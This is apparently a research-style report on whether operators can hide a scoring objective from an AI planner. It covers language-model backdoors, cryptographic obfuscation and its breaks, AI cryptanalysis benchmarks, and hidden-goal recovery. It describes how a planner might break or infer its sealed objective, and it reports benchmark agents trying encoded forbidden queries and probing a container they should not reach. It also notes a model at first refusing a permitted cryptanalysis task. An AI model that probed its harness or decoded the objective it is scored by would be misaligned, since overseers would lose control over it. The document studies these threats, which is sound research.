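Christiano and colleagues give a much faster way than learning to find a trigger in decision trees, which answer a series of yes-or-no questions about the input to reach a result. The method assumes that all inputs are equally likely. If the trigger reaches its result after $a$ questions in the original tree and $b$ in the altered one, the two trees disagree on at least a fraction $2^{-(a+b)}$ of inputs. When the attacker may alter only a fraction $2^{-80}$, at least one of the two paths must have 40 questions or more. In a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, a random input has less than a one in a billion chance of following a path that long. The defender can therefore run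 the tree once, count the questions, and flag the input if there are 40 or more.

No one yet knows whether efficient defences exist for all shallow circuits, whose number of layers grows only logarithmically with input length. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn this class of circuits.

### Rules that enter a network through its training data

Designers usually train a scoring network on examples that people have labelled, rather than writing its weights by hand. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) proves that this limits what they can hide. The theorem concerns a secret yes-or-no rule that decides which inputs trigger a backdoor, and it assumes that the rule affects training only through the labels. If training on a set of labelled examples produces a network that follows the rule, the training procedure is a way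 to learn the rule. Someone who knows the procedure and has as many labelled examples from the same distribution can run it again and get an equally accurate copy. So if no efficient algorithm can learn a rule, no efficient training procedure can install it from labels alone.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules of the same form, each with a secret key. For the first rule, the key was a single secret position in the input, and the attacker's success at installing the rule rose together with the defender's success at reconstructing it. For the second, recovering the key meant solving a problem closely related to learning with errors, and both attacker and defender did no better than chance.

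The same argument applies to a yes-or-no objective that designers train into a network. If the planner can query the network, it can get labels for its own drafts without the designers' data. It still needs drafts like the ones the designers used, and enough computing power to repeat the training. For a large network that could be a lot of computing power, but of the same order as the designers used.

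The theorem does not cover secrets that reach a network in other ways. In the second theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues, a dishonest trainer hides a key by tampering with the random numbers. Someone who sets the weights directly could also hide a key in them.

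## Whether the obfuscators can be built and trusted

An indistinguishability obfuscator is useful to the grid's operators only if someone can build one and the operators have reason to believe its security proof. Such proofs assume that certain problems are hard to solve. Some of these problems have withstood decades of attacks, but cryptographers invented others specifically to build these obfuscators, and broke several of them soon afterwards.

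### The first candidate and its multilinear maps

Barak and colleagues defined iO in 2001, but nobody had a plausible construction until 2013, when Garg and colleagues published *Candidate Indistinguishability Obfuscation and Functional Encryption for all Circuits*. Their obfuscator rewrites a program as a series of steps, each with two matrices. Each step reads one bit of the input, and the user picks one matrix if the bit is 0 and the other if it is 1. The product of the chosen matrices determines the output. To hide the matrix entries, Garg and colleagues used a multilinear map, which lets anyone add and multiply hidden numbers a limited number of times and test whether the result is zero, but is supposed to reveal nothing else.

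In practice the maps revealed more than whether a result was zero. They hide each number under random noise, and when a result is zero, the test for zero returns a value that depends only on the noise and the map's secret parameters. An attacker who collects enough of these values can use them to set up and solve equations, which cryptographers call a zeroizing attack. Cheon and colleagues recovered all the secrets of one leading map this way in 2015. A year later, Miles, Sahai and Zhandry used a related attack on several obfuscators built on another map and could tell apart the scrambled versions of two equivalent programs, so those obfuscators failed the definition of iO. Designers repaired the maps several times, and attackers broke many of the repairs.

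In *Implementing BP-Obfuscation Using Graph-Induced Encoding* (2017), Halevi, Halevi and colleagues wrote code for a simplified descendant of the 2013 candidate. To make it feasible, they left out random factors that protect against mixed-input attacks. In such an attack, the user picks the matrix for 0 at one step and the matrix for 1 at a later step that reads the same bit. For the grid, this would be like scoring a schedule that has a crew working on Tuesday when the program counts overtime but off on Tuesday when it counts blackouts. Without the protection, the obfuscator can handle only programs that read each input bit once.

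### What Jain, Lin and Sahai assumed

In August 2020, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai posted *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, which uses a bilinear map in place of a multilinear one. A bilinear map allows only one multiplication of hidden numbers. Cryptographers had been building encryption and signature schemes on such maps for about twenty years, and nobody had found a comparable weakness. Jain, Lin and Sahai arranged the computation so that most of it uses numbers the attacker may see, and no step multiplies more than two hidden numbers together. They proved that iO exists if four problems are hard:

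- Learning with errors (LWE), the problem that also protects compute-and-compare programs.
- Learning parity with noise over large fields. This also means recovering a secret from noisy linear equations, but here most of the equations are exact and a few are completely wrong.
- Telling the output of a very simple pseudorandom generator from random bits. Each output bit depends on only a fixed number of seed bits, yet the output is considerably longer than the seed.
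- A version of the Diffie–Hellman problem in groups that have a bilinear map.

The proof requires all four assumptions to hold even against attackers with somewhat more than polynomial time. In 2022 the same three researchers gave a proof that does not need LWE.

A large quantum computer would break the assumption about bilinear maps. In these groups, someone who sees $g$ and $g^a$ should not be able to find $a$, but Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm finds it efficiently on a quantum computer. The attacker can then raise $g^b$ to the power $a$ and check whether a given element equals $g^{ab}$. Under the Diffie–Hellman assumption, this check is infeasible. *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (Barhoush, Morimae and Movassagh, 2026) reports that no known construction from well-founded assumptions avoids this problem.

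The operators should take this seriously even if such a computer is a long way off. Once the planner has the scrambled program, the operators cannot reliably take it back, since someone may have copied it. A quantum computer built in fifteen years could still expose what the program hid.

Computing time was a more immediate obstacle. Schneier (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, welcomed the theoretical result but called it "not even remotely close to being practical". He expected even fairly simple calculations to take several days.

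### The search for a quantum-resistant version

No known quantum algorithm solves lattice problems such as LWE efficiently, so most attempts at quantum-resistant iO start from these problems. Nobody has built iO from LWE alone. Simpler starting points look even less promising. Barhoush and colleagues cite a proof that, under standard complexity assumptions, nobody can build iO from one-way functions or collision-resistant hash functions used only as black boxes.

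A scrambled program has to contain a hint that lets its user remove the noise and read the answer. It is difficult to provide this hint without exposing the secret. Designers have therefore assumed that the learning with errors (LWE) problem stays hard even when the attacker also gets certain hints.

One widely used assumption of this kind, evasive LWE, is about an attacker who has noisy equations based on a public matrix $B$ and a hint, a matrix $K$ of small numbers for which $BK = P$. The assumption is that the hint is useful only for turning equations based on $B$ into equations based on $P$. Under this assumption, if both sets of equations look random without the hint, the equations based on $B$ still look random with it.

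In 2025, Agrawal and colleagues published counterexamples to versions of the evasive LWE assumption in which the attacker does not see the random choices behind the matrices. Hsieh, Jain and Lin also published counterexamples that year, using zeroizing attacks, the type that had broken the multilinear maps. Sora Suegami, who designs obfuscators based on evasive LWE, replied in *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop* (2025) that designers can prevent the attacks by either rounding certain values or requiring an honestly designed pseudorandom function inside the construction.

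Such replies are possible because evasive LWE covers every way of generating the matrices and their accompanying side information. Barhoush and colleagues contrast it with falsifiable assumptions, for which an efficient referee can set the attacker a challenge and check whether the attacker has won. Unlike LWE, evasive LWE is not falsifiable in this sense. When someone breaks one version, designers can exclude it and keep the rest. This may be sound, but it makes it hard to say how much confidence the remaining versions deserve.

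Hsieh, Jain and Lin also built iO from a new assumption, circular security with random opening. Circular security means that an encryption scheme stays secure even when it encrypts its own key. The new assumption says this holds even if the attacker also gets "openings", the random choices that would produce certain encryptions of zero. They designed the openings to look random and to reveal nothing obvious about the encryption noise, because leaks about the noise had undermined earlier assumptions.

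Their assumption is falsifiable but very new. In August 2026, Barhoush and colleagues described the hint-based assumptions introduced for iO as ad hoc and noted that several had been broken. They did not single out this one, and it is unclear whether anyone has broken it since 2025. If the planner were a capable codebreaker, the operators would have even less reason to rely on a problem that few people have tried to solve.

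Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025), in *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete*, prove that anyone who can obfuscate pseudorandom functions, in a suitable average-case sense, can use LWE to obfuscate every program. The resulting obfuscator resists quantum attackers if LWE and the obfuscator for pseudorandom functions both do. The proof again needs security against attackers with more than polynomial time. The missing piece may therefore be a way to obfuscate pseudorandom functions, even though they would be useless as objectives themselves.

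They also construct a weaker kind of obfuscator from LWE and a heuristic about one particular pseudorandom function. It is allowed to take exponential time to scramble a program, and its output only has to be somewhat shorter than a full table of the program's answers. Their security proof for it covers only attackers without quantum computers.

For ordinary programs, Barhoush and colleagues consider quantum-resistant iO open in both directions. Nobody has built it from standard assumptions, and nobody has shown that the usual kinds of security proof cannot work. (Their own theorem rules out a restricted class of proofs for obfuscators that scramble quantum programs.)

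### Running code for Diamond iO

Machina iO, a team in the Ethereum Foundation's research group PSE, has written code for a lattice-based design described in *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025). To run a scrambled program on an $L$-bit input, the user starts with an encoded vector and multiplies it by one matrix for each bit, again choosing between a matrix for 0 and a matrix for 1. With 64 bits, 128 matrices cover all $2^{64}$ inputs, about 18 billion billion. The final vector encodes the input and an encrypted version of the program, and the user computes the answer from it.

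Suegami explains that if the encodings of two inputs used the same secret vector and public matrix, a user could subtract one encoding from the other. The terms that mask the secret would cancel, and the user could work out the secret from what was left. Diamond iO therefore gives each input its own secret by multiplying a starting vector by one random matrix per input bit.

The lattice part of the design protects only programs whose answers look random. To scramble an ordinary scoring program, the obfuscator first flips some bits of each score according to a public hash of the input. The user computes the same hash and flips them back, so the planner would still see a score of 71. The security proof assumes an idealised hash function, which real hashes only approximate.

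The proof also assumes both LWE and a version of evasive LWE in which the attacker does not see the random choices. It needs a new assumption as well, which the team calls all-product LWE. Suegami and colleagues argue that this new assumption avoids one known attack on similar constructions. That is a reasonable first check, but other cryptographers will have to test the assumption before the operators can rely on it.

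The code that Suegami presented in 2025 was further from a working seal than the theory was. It inserted input bits exactly as the theory requires, but it encrypted a built-in key instead of a whole program, supported only linear operations on encrypted data, and left out the hash. The team had also found that it could not prove its original pseudorandom function secure, and Suegami warned that the parameters might be too optimistic.

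In *MachinaIO*, the team's project proposal, Sora and Enrico add that the implementation could take only a few input bits. To match the security proof, some parameters would have to grow roughly in proportion to $2^L$. The team planned to ignore this requirement until it had a production-level application, since parameters too small for the proof do not necessarily allow an attack. This is sensible for a prototype, but operators using these parameters would have no proof of security.

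The best available figures for the time and storage that obfuscation requires are second-hand. Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO*, a podcast newsletter about an interview with the team, reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take over 6 hours and produce a 50 GB file. If "4-bit" refers to the input, the program has only 16 possible inputs, and a table of their scores from 0 to 100 would fit in 14 bytes. The planner could fill in that table with 16 queries, so even perfect obfuscation could not keep the scores secret at this size.

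PSE's 2026 roadmap, *Machina iO*, scheduled the obfuscation of programs with at least 64 input bits for the third quarter. Another version of the roadmap has an easier goal, which the team could meet by estimating the hardware and running time that 64 bits would need. The quarter ended on 30 September, and it is unclear whether the team achieved either goal. Even 64 bits hold only eight characters of plain text.

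The team's estimates for the full design show how much the prototype leaves out. In the June 2026 revision of their abstract, Suegami and colleagues still call iO "far from practical". They estimate that their method is at least $2^{118}$ times faster at one major step, turning a simpler kind of encryption into iO. That step now takes less than $10^{-31}$ per cent of the estimated time to run the scrambled program. Even if it took a billionth of a second, the whole run would take more than $10^{24}$ seconds, or about 30 million billion years.

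Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave a similar assessment in a June 2026 essay. He described the running times as "literally galactic", according to Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin calls obfuscation the final boss of cryptography*, but compared the state of iO to that of zk-SNARKs in about 2010. zk-SNARKs are short proofs that a computation is correct, which can keep its inputs private, and they have since become practical. Buterin suggested that researchers and AI tools could now make iO orders of magnitude more efficient. The comparison is a good reason not to call practical iO impossible, though the estimate above would have to fall by some 24 orders of magnitude to reach one second.

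### The size of a real objective

Suppose the operators' objective is a reward model (a neural network that scores an AI system's work) with 7 billion parameters. It performs roughly 7 billion multiplications for every fragment of text it reads, usually a word or part of one.

Sora and Enrico cite an earlier benchmark for one of the building blocks they expected to use. In that benchmark, evaluating a tree of logic gates on 1,024 encoded bits took 9.4 seconds, or about 9 thousandths of a second per gate. At that rate, a single fragment would take about 200 years, even if each multiplication in the reward model took only 100 gates. Running many gates in parallel would shorten this, but a reward model also has far more layers of gates than the tree's ten, which tends to make each gate require more computation.

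For large programs, the team would do most of the computation with fully homomorphic encryption, which lets people compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. The team does not intend to put such programs through the obfuscator directly.

### Why homomorphic encryption is no substitute

Homomorphic encryption is much closer to practical use than iO. *Updates on HEIR homomorphic encryption* (Kun, 2026) describes a set of downloadable example programs. The simplest and fastest is a neural network that detects credit card fraud, with three layers of 128, 64 and 2 outputs. A user can run it under encryption with a one-line command. It is tiny compared with a reward model, but it is a complete network that does a recognisable job.

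The grid's operators could encrypt their scoring rule in this way and give it to the planner. The planner could then apply the encrypted rule to a draft without being able to read the rule. But the score would also be encrypted, so the planner could not tell whether it was 62 or 71.

Someone with the key has to decrypt the score. If the planner has the key, it can decrypt the rule as well. If the operators keep the key and decrypt scores on request, the planner again has only query access and cannot work during a network outage. The operators could more easily provide that access by running the rule on their own server. Decrypting scores would also require them to check each request, because the planner could submit part of the encrypted rule as if it were a score and get it back decrypted.

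The operators could instead split the key among a committee, so that several members must cooperate to decrypt anything. Suegami and Bottazzi (2025), in *Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO*, argue that designs based on homomorphic encryption cannot avoid such committees. Enough members must stay honest and online for as long as the planner needs scores.

Sora and Enrico want to replace the committee with a small obfuscated program that contains the key. The planner would compute the encrypted score itself and prove that it had applied the rule correctly. The program would check the proof and then decrypt the score. It could stay small even if the rule were a reward model with billions of parameters, because the planner would do the heavy computation under homomorphic encryption. But the program has to take the whole proof as input, and the lattice-based proofs that the team has considered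 are longer than 10 KB, or about 80,000 bits, which is 1,250 times the team's target input length for 2026.

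## Experiments in which AI systems attack ciphers and signature schemes

A capable AI system might discover that one of the problems protecting a sealed secret is easier than cryptographers thought. This seemed remote when *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that every model it tested struggled with ciphers of medium difficulty. A year later, models were finding flaws that experts had missed.

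### Keys in a separate container

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) gives AI agents 191 tasks, each to break one cryptographic scheme. Most of the schemes were entries in four competitions held by NIST, the US standards agency. The agent works in one container (an isolated software environment) and has the scheme's full source code. The keys are in a second container, which answers only the queries the rules permit. A planner would be in much the same position if it could query the scoring program and knew how the program worked, but didn't know the key inside it.

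To pass, the agent must submit a script that wins against newly drawn keys without further help. In some tasks the script only has to tell two cases apart, so random guessing would be right half the time. Those scripts must win at least 17 of 20 games, which random guessing would achieve about 0.1% of the time.

Tier 1 consists of 49 schemes that people have already broken in practice. Tier 2 has 142 schemes, of which four have known attacks that run too slowly for Tier 1 and the rest have no known practical attack. The agents attacked most Tier 2 schemes both at full strength and in three weakened versions. Each of the five models had two attempts at each task, with two hours per attempt.

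| Model | Tier 1 schemes broken, of 49 | Tier 2 schemes broken in any version | Tier 2 schemes broken at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 24 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 37 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 29 | 9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 31 | 10 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 61 | 12 |

The Tier 1 figures range from 65% to 86%. Two older or smaller models did far worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke nine schemes and Claude Haiku 4.5 broke none.

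When Fluri and colleagues gave Mythos 5 sixteen hours instead of two, it broke 47 of the 49 Tier 1 schemes and 21 of the Tier 2 schemes at full strength. It usually spent the extra time building and running attacks. In about 49 of the 57 Tier 2 tasks it newly solved, it had found the weakness within two hours. A planner that runs for years would have plenty of time to build and run such attacks.

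### Bugs, vague specifications and two real flaws

Together, the five models broke 14 different schemes at full strength in the two-hour runs. Ten of these had bugs in their reference code, the sample program that designers submit with a scheme. The code for one hash function, for example, skipped parts of the message. Two more had specifications so vague that a programmer could follow them correctly and still write an insecure program. The other two had flaws in the design itself. Faulty code also accounts for about a fifth of the Tier 1 breaks.

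One of the two flawed designs was SpoC, an encryption scheme that mishandles empty messages. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently recovered its entire 128-bit key with the same two queries, so limiting queries does not help against a flaw like this. As far as Fluri and colleagues know, nobody had reported this attack before.

The other was KINDI, a key-exchange scheme. Its designers left out a standard safeguard because they had published a proof that the scheme was secure without it. Mythos 5 recovered the key anyway, which exposed a mistake in the proof. This is a reason for caution about obfuscators' security proofs, which are longer and have been checked by fewer people.

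When a scheme held up, Opus 4.8 built its own copy, tried a real attack on it and then conceded. Most of the models attacked the test software instead. They tried odd spellings and encodings of forbidden queries, and looked for parts of the second container that they were not supposed to reach. GPT-5.5 was the most persistent, running hundreds of scripted sessions at a time. The container didn't expose any such parts, but the grid operators' server would have to withstand the same attacks, and its programmers probably wouldn't have designed it to do so.

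### Attacks that a model might remember

Every Tier 1 scheme has a published attack, which a model could have learned in training. The rules forbade looking up attacks, and Fluri and colleagues found no sign that any agent had done so, but an agent could still have used an attack it remembered. On one scheme, Mythos 5 wrote that known attacks existed and that it had to work from first principles.

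The best check on whether the models are only repeating published attacks is AIMer, a Korean signature scheme. Researchers published an efficient attack on its core in May 2026, after the training cutoffs of all the tested models. The attack applies when someone reuses one secret with several public values, and it gets easier as the number of values grows. The published method succeeds with 15 values in about an hour and with 11 in about 33 hours. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 recovered the secret with 25 values, using a shortcut that is not in the paper. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 succeeded only with an unlimited supply of values, and no model succeeded with 15. On this evidence, the models can do real cryptanalysis without a published attack to copy, though they fell well short of the human experts here. Because the result covers only one scheme, Fluri and colleagues call it suggestive rather than decisive.

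### HAWK, a young scheme with a public key

HAWK, a signature scheme published in 2022, was a candidate in NIST's search for signatures that resist quantum computers. In July 2026, after HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported a much faster attack, found with the model Claude Mythos Preview.

The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in computing fees. The one researcher who supervised it had a background in theoretical computer science but no expertise in lattices, on which HAWK is based. The researcher mostly advised on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas.

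For HAWK-256, a small version meant for testing, the attack cut the expected effort of recovering a key from $2^{64}$ steps to $2^{38}$, a factor of 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the released code should recover a HAWK-256 key in about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. For the larger versions, *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) gives estimates of $2^{108}$ steps instead of $2^{150}$ for HAWK-512, and $2^{182}$ instead of $2^{288}$ for HAWK-1024. By these estimates the exponents fell by 28% and 37%, less than the halving of key strength that Anthropic describes. Nobody can carry out $2^{108}$ steps, but HAWK-512 was supposed to require $2^{128}$. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026), the cryptographer JP Aumasson called the attack a meaningful break.

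People had done much of the groundwork. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, had proved that anyone who knew a certain kind of symmetry in the underlying lattice could halve HAWK's security bits. They left open how to find such a symmetry, and Mythos Preview found one. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Van Gent now thinks only one modest step had been missing, and a human reached similar results later that week. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said the attack weakened this particular design but not the underlying mathematics. Larger keys can still make HAWK secure, but they make it too inefficient to compete.

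*On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it from the NIST process on 29 July, one day after the announcement. A few weeks earlier, Saarinen had used AI to test a claimed attack on HAWK. Four researchers had said in June that the attack would run in polynomial time if four plausible guesses about numbers were right. Saarinen spent two days trying to program it with help from Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and traced its failure to one of the guesses. Cong Ling, one of the four researchers, then wrote to NIST's forum that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis". So AI systems can also help show quickly that a claimed attack fails, which is useful to designers deciding whether an assumption is still safe.

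An attacker of HAWK starts from the public key, which the signer computes from the secret key and publishes so that others can check signatures. The attacker can study this key without sending any queries, much as a planner with code access can study a scrambled program.

### AES, a secret key behind queries

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is a better match for query access. With a secret key inside, it is a function that takes 128 bits and returns 128 bits, and designers use it wherever they need a pseudorandom function. (It never returns the same output for two inputs, as a random function occasionally would, but an attacker needs around $2^{64}$ queries to notice.)

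AES with 128-bit keys scrambles its input in ten rounds. Cryptographers study weaker versions with fewer rounds to measure the cipher's security margin. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had made the best attack of its type on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster. But the attacker needs the outputs for $2^{105}$ inputs it chooses, which would take about 1.3 million billion years to collect at a billion queries per second.

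Mythos Preview at first would not engage with the problem because it considered an improvement impossible. After some persuasion, it worked almost entirely alone. It came up with the main idea after three days. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that the attack was correct, because nobody can run it to test it. The HAWK attack was far easier to check because it produces keys.

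Nobody has broken all ten rounds. Aumasson thinks this negative result may matter more than the attack, because Mythos Preview found nothing stronger even on the reduced version. The evidence comes from one model over a short period and adds to some 25 years of attempts by people.

Less popular ciphers may have smaller security margins. LEA, a cipher for small devices, has 24 rounds, and the best published attack on a 13-round version needs $2^{98}$ pairs of inputs. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview can recover that version's key from fewer than $2^{30}$ inputs in under an hour on a desktop computer. Anthropic was still studying this result in July, and the attack doesn't apply to the full 24 rounds. Even so, operators who want to seal a secret behind a keyed function have good reason to choose AES over a cipher that few people have attacked.

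### Structured lattices

A result from November 2026 bears more directly on a long-studied assumption. Anthropic published four papers on lattices, based on work by unreleased Claude models. The main paper gives a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattice problems, including some versions of learning with errors (LWE). In these versions, the equations follow a repeating algebraic pattern, which makes encryption faster and keys shorter. Two of NIST's new standards rely on problems of this kind.

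The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of academic cryptographers that had advance access, assessed the work in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). If $n$ is the size of each structured piece and the number of pieces (the rank) stays fixed, the running time is

$$n^{O(\log n)}.$$

Cryptographers call this running time quasi-polynomial. It grows faster than any polynomial, so the algorithm is not efficient in the strict sense, but it grows far more slowly than an exponential. As $n$ doubles from 1,024 to 2,048, a time of exactly $n^{\log_2 n}$ would rise from $2^{100}$ to $2^{121}$, while an exponential time of $2^n$ would rise from $2^{1024}$ to $2^{2048}$.

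The algorithm is not yet a practical threat. CIRG estimates that even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards, and older attacks need much less computation. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher, who points out that the running time also grows exponentially with a power of the rank. The standards reach higher security levels by raising the rank and leaving $n$ at 256.

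Bart Preneel, a cryptographer at KU Leuven, called the attack "a big theoretical result" in iTnews' *Anthropic says mathematical find raises questions about some forms of post-quantum encryption*, but said it would need many more breakthroughs to become a real threat. CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will reach practical systems. Anthropic also published the main claims in the proof-checking language Lean, according to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, so they are less likely to contain a hidden mistake than most new mathematics.

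The result is good news for obfuscating compute-and-compare programs, which relies on plain LWE. Plain LWE has no repeating pattern, Anthropic found no better attack on it, and according to CIRG the other findings strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. But the proofs behind several iO constructions need their assumptions to hold against attackers with somewhat more than polynomial time. If a designer switched to structured lattices to save computing time, a quasi-polynomial quantum attack might contradict this stronger assumption. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Vitalik Buterin responded that people who build systems for computing on encrypted data "desperately need" other foundations, at least as a backup.

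According to a footnote in CIRG's statement, OpenAI has also refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a well-known conjecture in complexity theory that certain logic problems take exponential time to solve. Recent attacks use this refutation to solve structured lattice problems on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. The conjecture is not itself the basis of a cipher, but many researchers had relied on it, and its refutation makes it harder to argue that a belief is safe merely because it is old.

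### How new obfuscation assumptions compare

So far, AI systems have found many implementation errors and several flaws in new designs. They have also weakened a family of established lattice assumptions in theory, but nobody has published a practical break, found by AI, of a long-studied problem or cipher such as plain LWE or full AES.

The assumptions that cryptographers invented for iO are more like HAWK than like AES, but HAWK received more scrutiny. Its designers published a small version for others to attack, and NIST asked for more analysis of HAWK's assumptions when it promoted the scheme to the third round in May 2026. All-product LWE and circular security with random opening have received far less attention, and human attackers have already broken several versions of evasive LWE. If a flaw in one of these assumptions is as easy to find as HAWK's was, a capable planner might find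 it for about the same $100,000.

Even an old scheme can be weak at unusual parameters. Saarinen used AI experiments to develop an attack on McEliece encryption, a design from the 1970s, and recovered the keys of five public challenges. Three of them took between three and seven minutes on a laptop. The attack works only for particular parameters and does not threaten the standardised version. An obfuscator that uses a well-known problem at unusual sizes therefore can't rely fully on that problem's reputation for security.

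Designers can use the same AI systems to attack a new assumption before they publish it. Surviving a $100,000 attack would be better evidence for the assumption than a few years without a reported break. This test is easiest for a falsifiable assumption, where a program can check whether an attack succeeded, as in CryptanalysisBench, and harder for evasive LWE.

The evidence also depends on what AI companies choose to publish. The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption* cites a report that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told the company's researchers to stop using its models to attack encryption because a major breakthrough could "melt the internet". The absence of a published attack is weaker evidence of security if companies stop looking for attacks or don't publish what they find. CIRG has asked companies to report which cryptographic systems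 their models failed to break and how much effort they spent on each.

Aaronson told the same outlet that it would be "a miracle" if all of today's cryptography survived AI unscathed. To prepare, CIRG recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and making each one quick to replace. Operators can follow that advice for a scoring program kept on their own server, but not for a scrambled copy that the planner already holds.

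## Experiments in which a hidden goal or model is recovered from behaviour

In other experiments on recovering secrets, the system is unencrypted but the attacker cannot see inside it, and has to work out its goal, rule or weights from what it does. The grid operators would be relying on the same protection if they kept a readable scoring program on their server and prevented the planner from ever seeing the file.

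### Games that come without a goal

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small computer games released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of general intelligence for AI systems. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but nobody explains the rules or what counts as winning. ARC Prize tells an AI system only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win.

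The player has to try things, watch what changes and guess what counts as winning. If the guess is right, the level ends and a harder one begins. In one game, people need fewer than five actions for the first level and about 50 for the sixth. ARC Prize aimed for levels that random play would win at most once in 10,000 attempts, though the first level can be easier because it serves as a tutorial. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level.

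An AI system that finishes a level in $a$ actions scores $(h/a)^2$, where $h$ is the number of actions a typical successful person needs, with a small bonus for using fewer actions than the person. Taking 100 actions where people take 10 earns 1%. The totals are hard to interpret because a system could score 30% by finishing every level with about 1.8 times as many actions as people, or by matching people in 30% of the games and completing no levels in the rest.

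At launch the best model scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The human baseline was then the second-best of ten players. ARC Prize later switched to the easier baseline described above, and its revised paper gives 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6. Later scores come from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. All the scores in the table were obtained with ARC Prize's official harness, the software that connects a model to the game, which is now called the Standard harness. With this harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects.

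| Model | Score with the Standard harness |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The rise from the first row to the last took about six months. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9%, but with the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features OpenAI designed for its own models. Many reports compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW did too, and says the two figures come from different tests.

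OpenAI had already shown how much these features matter in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with them. That is nearly five times 7.8%, not three times, so the two figures are probably not directly comparable. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, replied that it is fair to use general settings available to every customer, but not software built for the benchmark.

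Memory seems to have helped Astra more than extra reasoning did. It scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% at maximum effort with only its own notes. Garcia's oblivious agent is supposed to stay ignorant partly by forgetting scores, and the comparison suggests that forgetting makes a goal harder to find. But forgetting also makes the goal harder to reach, since a player needs its memory for both. And with only its notes, Astra still did well in most of the games, or at least passably in nearly all of them.

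With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. In a separate test, ARC Prize let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote programs that modelled the guards' patrols, and another that checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. Those programs are a surrogate for the game, and a planner could build a surrogate for a scoring rule in the same way.

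The results are weaker evidence about goals that someone wants to keep secret, because ARC Prize built the games so that people could discover the goal within minutes, using only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. The mechanics never vary at random, and each level has a definite end. The score also combines finding the goal with learning the controls and carrying out a plan, so readers cannot tell from it how often a model understood the goal but played badly.

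Developers may also have prepared their models for this kind of game. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one Witness game before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on another that combined rules in a less familiar way.

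Scores on the 25 public games are even weaker evidence. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a self-reported score of 100% on them for an agent called Tycho, but a program that ARC Prize released gets the same score by replaying human players' moves.

### Black boxes that a language model can question

In ARC-AGI-3 the player always chooses its own actions. Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, tested how much that choice matters. They asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to describe a hidden rule after seeing inputs and outputs. Some of the rules were short programs that turn a list of numbers into one number. Others were artificial languages, where the task was to say which strings of letters the language allows. The rest were equations from economics for the value of a basket of goods:

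$$U = \left(\sum_i a_i x_i^r\right)^{1/r}$$

Here $x_i$ is the amount of good $i$, $a_i$ is its weight, and $r$ determines how easily one good can replace another. GPT-4o could submit two baskets and find out which was worth more, but not by how much. A planner is in a similar position when a sealed component only shows it which of two schedules is better.

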